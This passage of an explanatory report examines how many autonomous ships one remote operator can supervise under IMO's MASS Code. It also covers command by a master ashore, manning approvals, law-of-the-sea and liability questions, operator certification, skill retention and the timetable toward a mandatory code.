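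These displays reduce the load on a quiet watch, but all six lights can be green even when the software has made a mistake it hasn't detected. The operator could find such a mistake by regularly checking each ship's full radar and camera picture. One MARIN participant proposed a reminder for any ship that the operator hadn't looked at for a while.

If several ships need help at the same time, the SEAMLESS plan is to pass responsibility to another crew. This works very well as long as calls are independent. When one operator supervises six ships, roughly one call in nine comes while the operator is busy. When five operators share 30 ships, about one in a thousand comes while all five are busy. Fog over ten of those ships would still overwhelm the centre, because they would all need help at once. The second crew also starts without knowing the ship, and the operator who could brief them is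 dealing with an emergency.

The operator could instead hand over the ships that are doing well, which leaves more time for a briefing. The MUNIN plan would have allowed this, since it included one relief operator and a spare six-ship workstation for every 30 ships. No experiment seems to have compared the two arrangements.

MUNIN also planned for every 30 ships to share a supervisor, a captain, an engineer and a separate situation room for emergencies. The operator could hand an emergency to this team and return to the other ships, but had to call for help first, and in the project's trials one operator called the captain late. Alerting the captain automatically for certain alarms would avoid that delay. Each team could handle only one serious emergency at a time.

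Working centres have adopted parts of this structure. Massterly has planned a centre in which a supervisor acts as master over three operators, who serve as officers of the watch while software does the work of lookout and helmsman. Seafar's centre in Duisburg has three workplaces for skippers and one for a traffic controller, who monitors the vessels and is the senior contact, according to Splash247's *Seafar starts up Germany’s first remote-controlled inland waterway shipping centre*.

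The extra staff raise the cost per ship. MUNIN's plan comes to nine people on duty for 30 ships: five operators, a relief operator, a supervisor, a captain and an engineer. That is 3.3 ships per person, compared with six if only the five operators are counted. Covering every shift takes about 1.5 salaries per ship.

### Where the ratios come from

The best-known figure, six ships per operator, comes from a schedule. Porathe explains that MUNIN's designers wanted each operator to spend ten minutes of every hour "virtually onboard" each ship, which limits the operator to six ships. The fan-out formula gives the same answer, 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6. The schedule leaves no time for an emergency or a break, and Porathe now jokes that he would choose five ships and ten minutes for coffee. Arholm describes another version, in which the operator spends five minutes on each ship and then half an hour watching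 them all. Arholm also notes that MUNIN's report marked its results as inconclusive.

The six-ship figure applied only to the open ocean with very little traffic. Porathe envisages fewer ships per operator in complex waters and probably one during mooring. A shift could mix port entrances with ocean passages, so that the operator is neither overloaded nor idle all day. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, however, argues that operators struggle to monitor even one uncrewed vessel with current interfaces.

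The clearest ratio in service is one chief engineer ashore for three ships, the *Yara Birkeland*, the *Marit* and the *Therese*, though this covers only machinery. Kongsberg points out that the chief engineer's job already involved a lot of monitoring, which makes it easier to move ashore than the navigator's. The ships also still have people on their bridges, and the technician who worked the first three-ship shift told WorkBoat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". The trial therefore provides little evidence about supervising three ships with nobody aboard.

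| Source | Ratio | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUNIN | Up to 6 ships per operator | Quiet ocean passages | Planning assumption |
| Arholm | 1, 3 or 6 ships per operator | Simulated coastal voyages | 13 participants, no safe limit established |
| WorkBoat365 | 3 ships per operator | Machinery, with crews aboard | Trial from February 2026 |
| Business in Antwerp | 20 barges for 6 control stations and 2 traffic-control posts | Inland barges | Stated capacity in 2022, with 12 barges in operation |

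The Antwerp average of 3.3 barges per control station is hard to compare with the other figures because captains disconnect from docked barges, so the number under way per captain may be well below that. Experts also disagree about how many ships one person could safely supervise. The MARIN participants gave answers from two to more than ten, and the most common answer, four, came from three people. In interviews by Christensen and colleagues, five participants imagined being responsible for ten ferries, but the trial used only one real vessel.

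An owner who has to justify a ratio in the Code's manning documents would learn more from a record of how often the ships call for help and how long each intervention lasts. Suppose the owner wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of another call during a 15-minute intervention. If each ship calls every ten hours on average, the formula allows three ships per operator. If each calls every 50 hours, it allows 11. But an operator with 11 such ships would get a call only about every four and a half hours, so could easily go through a four-hour watch without one and would have little recent practice when a call came.

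## Who is in command: the rules on masters, manning and training

An owner who wants one operator to supervise several ships needs approval from each ship's flag State, the country that registers the ship and enforces the rules on it. The MASS Code gives flag States a common basis for that decision. IMO phrased its provisions with "should", since the Code is voluntary for now. These provisions bear most directly on people:

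| Paragraph | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2.1 | One human master at any given time, on board or ashore, but on board if anyone else is | Whether one master may command several ships |
| 8.7.2 | Crew and operators "always" able and prepared to take over | How quickly |
| 8.7.4 | "Ample time" and sufficient information to do so | How many minutes |
| 16.5 | An override that is simple, independent and immediate | Whose override wins if two people disagree |
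| 18.2.5 | Control from one place at a time | How fast control must move between places |
| 5.9 | A manning document for each ship, and a joint plan for a centre that runs several | How many ships per operator |
| 6.4.2 | A possible review when a centre adds a second ship | When a review is necessary |

### One master, on board or ashore

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) emphasises that the master stays responsible for the ship at all times, even when not on board. Command is therefore different from control, as it already is when an officer runs the bridge of a conventional ship.

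An officer can wake a conventional master at any hour because the master lives on the ship, but a master ashore goes home after a shift. Under the Code, the master should receive the ship's alerts at all times, so in practice command will probably have to change with each shift. Three shifts a day would mean 1,095 changes of command a year, compared with a handful on a conventional ship. IMO allows several masters to take turns during a voyage, but each should first have enough time to establish situational awareness and become "fully familiar" with the ship and the centre. A master taking command of six ships at once would therefore need a long briefing.

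The rule that the master should be on board whenever anyone else is on board could have a large effect on costs, because an owner can't move the master ashore and leave a deckhand behind to handle the mooring lines. If Norway applied the rule to the *Marit*, which still has two people aboard, one of them would have to be the master. The plan to move the master's job ashore would work only once the ship sailed with no one aboard.

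The rule also fits badly with the Code's chapter on search and rescue. IMO wants people rescued by an autonomous ship to have a way of talking to the remote operations centre, which suggests that the ship may have no crew. But the rule on masters covers any "crew or persons on board", so read literally, it would require a master on a crewless ship that had rescued someone. IMO presumably meant people whose presence the owner has planned, although the text makes no exception for those rescued at sea.

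A master on board may disagree with an operator steering from ashore. Only one station can have control, so the master's override has to take control away from the operator. The Code doesn't rank the two stations, but under it the company should maintain the master's overriding authority. The safest design would therefore let the master's station take control without the operator's consent.

### Always ready, with ample time, for several ships

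Taken literally, the provisions on readiness are hard to reconcile. An operator has to keep following a ship to be always prepared to take it over, but someone who follows one ship closely can't follow five others. An operator who needs ample time to understand the situation also isn't ready in the everyday sense.

The provisions become consistent if the ship has to provide the time. "Prepared" then means able to take over within the period for which the ship can keep itself safe, by alerting the operator early, slowing down or entering a fallback state. The wording supports this reading, since IMO says that operators should "be provided with" ample time, which makes it a task for the designer and the owner. The condition is:

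time the ship can stay safe ≥ wait for the operator + time the operator needs to take over

Suppose an owner allows 10 minutes for an operator to take over, the longest emergency estimate in the survey of masters. With one ship per operator, the ship has to stay safe on its own for 10 minutes. With three, the operator may have just started a 15-minute intervention on another ship, which raises the wait to 25 minutes. If both other ships need help first, the wait is 40 minutes, and a ship at 12 knots covers 8 nautical miles in that time. On the open ocean, a ship may well be able to slow down or hold position for that long, but in a busy channel it often can't.

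This reading works for handovers but not for failures that set off no alarm, because the ship then does nothing to give people time to respond. In those cases, constant readiness is still hard to reconcile with responsibility for several ships.

Commanding several ships raises a similar difficulty. In 2023, according to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*, the group agreed that a master may be responsible for several ships at once "under certain conditions" and asked IMO's committees to work out the conditions. The adopted Code doesn't contain any. Under the Code, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control when an emergency alarm sounds and keep it until the emergency is over. If two ships have emergencies at once, the Code provides for another workstation to handle one ship's alerts, but the master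 would still be in command of both. Passing command to a second master takes time for familiarisation, which an emergency doesn't allow.

### Manning documents and missing numbers

IMO asks the flag State to approve a ratio of ships to operators for each case, rather than setting one itself. Both the ship and the centre need a minimum safe manning document, which lists the people required and whether each job is on board or ashore. A centre with several ships has a separate document for each, plus a master plan for its watches. If a centre runs six ships under three flags, all three governments have to approve the plan.

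The documents should cover fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. Owners should also submit a summary of how they divide tasks between people and systems, detailed enough for the flag State to assess the operators' expected workload. The form that comes with the centre's certificate has space for limits, including those related to the "human element" and the number of control stations. A flag State could use it to set a maximum of, say, three ships per operator in coastal waters.

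Adding a second ship requires a master plan, which the first ship's flag State has to approve. That government therefore gets a say in how the centre will divide its operators' attention, although it doesn't automatically have to repeat the first ship's risk assessment. The provision on adding a second ship looks weak by itself, because under it a review of the assumptions behind the first approval only "may be necessary".

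The main objection to this approach is that it sets no thresholds that a centre could fail to meet. The Code contains no figure for response time, ships per operator or how often operators must practise taking over. One flag State could approve three ships per operator at a centre where another would approve ten. Owners can choose where to register their ships, so they have a reason to prefer the more permissive State.

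IMO has set numerical limits for crews before, such as the STCW requirement of at least 10 hours of rest in any 24-hour period. But a sensible takeover time depends on the ship and the water, so a single limit could be too strict for an ocean passage and too lax for a harbour. The evidence is also limited, since the canal-ferry experiment and the MARIN sessions had only a few people in each condition. A reasonable compromise would be to require every owner to state a takeover time budget for each part of the voyage and show in tests that nearly all of its operators can meet it. This would make approvals comparable without setting one figure for every ship.

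Captain Elsayed is more cautious in *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute's magazine, and argues for adequate crewing even at the experimental stage. A crew would shorten many takeovers, but it would also remove much of the saving, and a crew that only watches the automation can itself lose situational awareness.

### Does required human control contradict autonomy?

The Code defines autonomous processes as ones that can determine their actions without human intervention, yet calls for human oversight of them. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), a law of the sea specialist who worked from an advanced draft, sees a contradiction here and doubts whether a fully autonomous function can exist under the Code in practice. She adds that the minimum manning rules strengthen this doubt. She also finds it unclear whether software may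 run a remote operation or a person must.

The adopted text answers part of this critique. It counts a process as autonomous if it acts by itself "under specified conditions", so the process remains autonomous even if a person is responsible for it and can step in outside those conditions. A thermostat, for example, controls the heating by itself, although somebody can turn it off. The manning document may assign every job to people ashore, so minimum manning doesn't necessarily mean a crew on board. The Code also allows the "agent" that performs a function to be software ashore, provided a human master remains responsible.

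The practical part of the critique is harder to answer. The software is only advisory if an operator has to verify every manoeuvre before the ship carries it out, but oversight is mostly nominal if the operator verifies none. IMO asks operators to verify decisions "as appropriate", which leaves the owner and the flag State to choose a level of verification between these extremes.

Many engineers would reply that people don't lose control simply because a machine acts first. The Maritime Executive's *Book Review* describes *Safety by Design*, a 2026 book whose editors treat "meaningful human control" as something to build into a system, so that people keep their situational awareness, authority to decide and ability to intervene. This is a good design aim, and it shows that autonomy and control can coexist in principle. A particular ship still has to meet that aim in practice, and an operator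 with six ships and a poor display might lack all three.

### Questions under the law of the sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires flag States to ensure that each ship is in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers, but it doesn't specify where they must be. A master ashore can therefore satisfy the wording, although the drafters in 1982 probably assumed that the master would be on board. A court might ask whether someone who can lose the connection to the ship is really in charge of it.

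The operations centre may also be outside the flag State. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* lists this among the issues for the group to consider. Under the Code, the flag State or an organisation it recognises certifies the centre for each ship, and the flag State can stop the operation by withdrawing the certificate. However, the flag State would generally need the host country's help to question an operator or search the centre after an accident.

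Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a coastal State's territorial sea, as long as they don't threaten its peace, good order or security. Friedman argues that an autonomous ship might risk losing this right by unintentionally gathering information or interfering with communications. The relevant items in UNCLOS refer to acts "aimed at" collecting information or interfering, which suggests that accidents don't count. Conventional ships also carry radar and cameras. But the coastal State would have reason to object under the general security test if a ship streamed continuous video of a naval base to a centre abroad.

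The Code's voluntary status matters here too. UNCLOS prevents coastal States from imposing their own manning rules on ships in innocent passage, unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. It is debatable whether a voluntary code that few countries have tried is generally accepted. At the meeting that adopted the Code, one country reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). A mandatory code would strengthen the legal position of crewless ships.

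Friedman asks whether a spill caused by software, without human intervention, would count as pollution under UNCLOS, which defines pollution as something that people introduce into the sea. The definition covers introducing substances "directly or indirectly", however, and an owner who sends a loaded tanker to sea under software control has arguably introduced any spilled cargo indirectly. Friedman suggests that keeping people in control might help to solve the problem.

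### Who is liable after an accident

Who or what was steering often makes little difference to liability for oil spills. International conventions on oil from tankers and on ships' fuel already make the shipowner strictly liable, so victims don't have to prove fault, although there are exceptions and financial limits.

For collisions, by contrast, the 1910 Collision Convention, which many countries apply, makes ships pay in proportion to their fault. If a collision is accidental or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss. If an autonomous ship steered into a fishing boat because its software failed in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the owner could argue that neither the company nor the master was at fault, and the fisherman might get nothing.

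The country that raised its right to regulate entry also wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The adopted preamble doesn't mention it. Under strict liability, the fisherman would not have to find an error in somebody else's software. But without exceptions, it could also make the autonomous ship's owner pay for a collision that a conventional ship caused by breaking the rules. A narrower option would be to presume that the autonomous ship was at fault unless its owner proved otherwise.

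The Code also permits owners to hire a separate company to run the operations centre. If a mistake by that company's operator causes a collision, the owner will probably still be liable to the other ship. The 1910 convention already holds a ship liable for a pilot's errors, even when the law required it to take the pilot. The owner and the company can divide the cost by contract.

A master who is responsible "at all times" could personally face prosecution for a manoeuvre that the software made and nobody had time to stop. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. IMO asks companies that develop or operate the software to make it auditable and to keep, for at least 30 days, records detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions. Such records could show, for example,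 that the alarm came 20 seconds before the collision, but whether that would clear the master depends on national law.

### The certificate a remote operator needs

Under the Code, remote operators should be qualified to at least the level STCW requires for the same job on board. Under STCW, a watch officer normally needs an approved training programme with at least 12 months at sea, or 36 months at sea without one. A master needs further years as an officer.

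Operators should then have additional training in remote operations, demonstrate that they can do the job, and learn how the systems on the ship and in the centre work. They should get to know each ship the centre assigns them to, including its emergency procedures. On ships with a crew, the people on board and ashore should practise emergencies and system failures together. No international syllabus covers this training yet. IMO plans to write guidance once it has some experience with the Code, and mandatory standards later.

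STCW was written for people on ships and requires the officer of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. The Code allows a flag State to treat a remote operations centre as such a location, even if it is hundreds of miles away. One delegation objected that nobody has enough experience of these centres to decide this, but the working group kept the provision.

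Some companies already hire experienced seafarers. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) reports that OMS, a survey company, employs certified master mariners as pilots for its uncrewed vessels and has them keep a continuous watch. Their certificates are valid for ships of 500 gross tonnage or more.

It is still unclear whether remote operators need time at sea. Former officers bring ship sense and good seamanship, which are hard to learn from a screen. The canal-ferry experiment, in which gamers did as well as licensed navigators, required little of either skill. But a strict sea-time requirement would exclude many of the people remote work was supposed to bring into the profession, such as wheelchair users who can't meet it. The phrase "to a level not less than" may let a flag State accept another route to the same competence, perhaps long simulator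 training and shorter supervised voyages.

The supply of experienced officers could also become a problem. The first remote operators can come from conventional ships, but cadets cannot train aboard crewless ones. If crewless ships replaced a large part of the fleet, fewer people could gain the sea time that the centres require.

### Keeping skills that operators rarely use

Seafarers have to renew their STCW certificates every five years, and 12 months of sea service in that period is normally enough to qualify. Under the Code, a flag State may count experience in a remote operations centre as equivalent. This is fair to people who have moved ashore, but it means an operator could keep a master's certificate for decades without returning to sea. That experience might also consist mostly of watching ships that need no help.

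Suppose five operators share a desk around the clock, supervising six ships that each need one urgent takeover a year. Each operator would handle an average of 1.2 urgent takeovers a year, or six over the life of a certificate. That is too few to maintain a skill, and each of the six might involve a different problem.

Research on airline pilots suggests that the thinking skills needed for flying fade before the manual ones. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If ship operators are similar, they need to practise working out where the ship is, what the traffic will do and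 whether the display is wrong, as well as steering with the joystick.

A monthly simulator session would give each operator 60 practice takeovers in five years, compared with six real ones. The sessions should include failures that set off no alarm, since handling these depends most on the operator's own judgement. Operators could also spend a few weeks a year at sea, or steer real ships by hand in quiet waters to stay familiar with how each one responds. IMO asks for drills and for watch duties that keep people attentive, but leaves the methods and frequency to owners and flag States.

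### The timetable to a mandatory code

IMO wants to use experience with the voluntary Code to write the mandatory one. Its current plan has four steps:

1. December 2026: start work on a framework for collecting that experience.
2. 2028: develop the mandatory Code and consider a new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force.
3. By 1 July 2030: adopt the mandatory Code.
4. 1 January 2032: the mandatory Code enters into force.

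The working group was supposed to start on the framework in May 2026 but ran out of time, so the Code took effect in July without a common format for reporting what happens under it. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists the next meeting for 14 to 18 December 2026, so the committee had made no decision on the framework as of early December.

Several delegations consider the last step unrealistic and have suggested 2036 instead. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, which it may still change. A delay would leave flag States to apply their own standards for longer. But if reporting starts in 2027, there will be only a year or so of comparable data when the drafting is due. If twenty ships each had one urgent takeover a year, they would produce about 20 cases in that time, too few to set a reliable limit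 on response times.

The committee also plans to have the working group design a reporting template in December. If the template includes fields for how long each takeover took, how much time was available and how many other ships the operator was supervising, even a few cases would be more useful than the estimates flag States have now.
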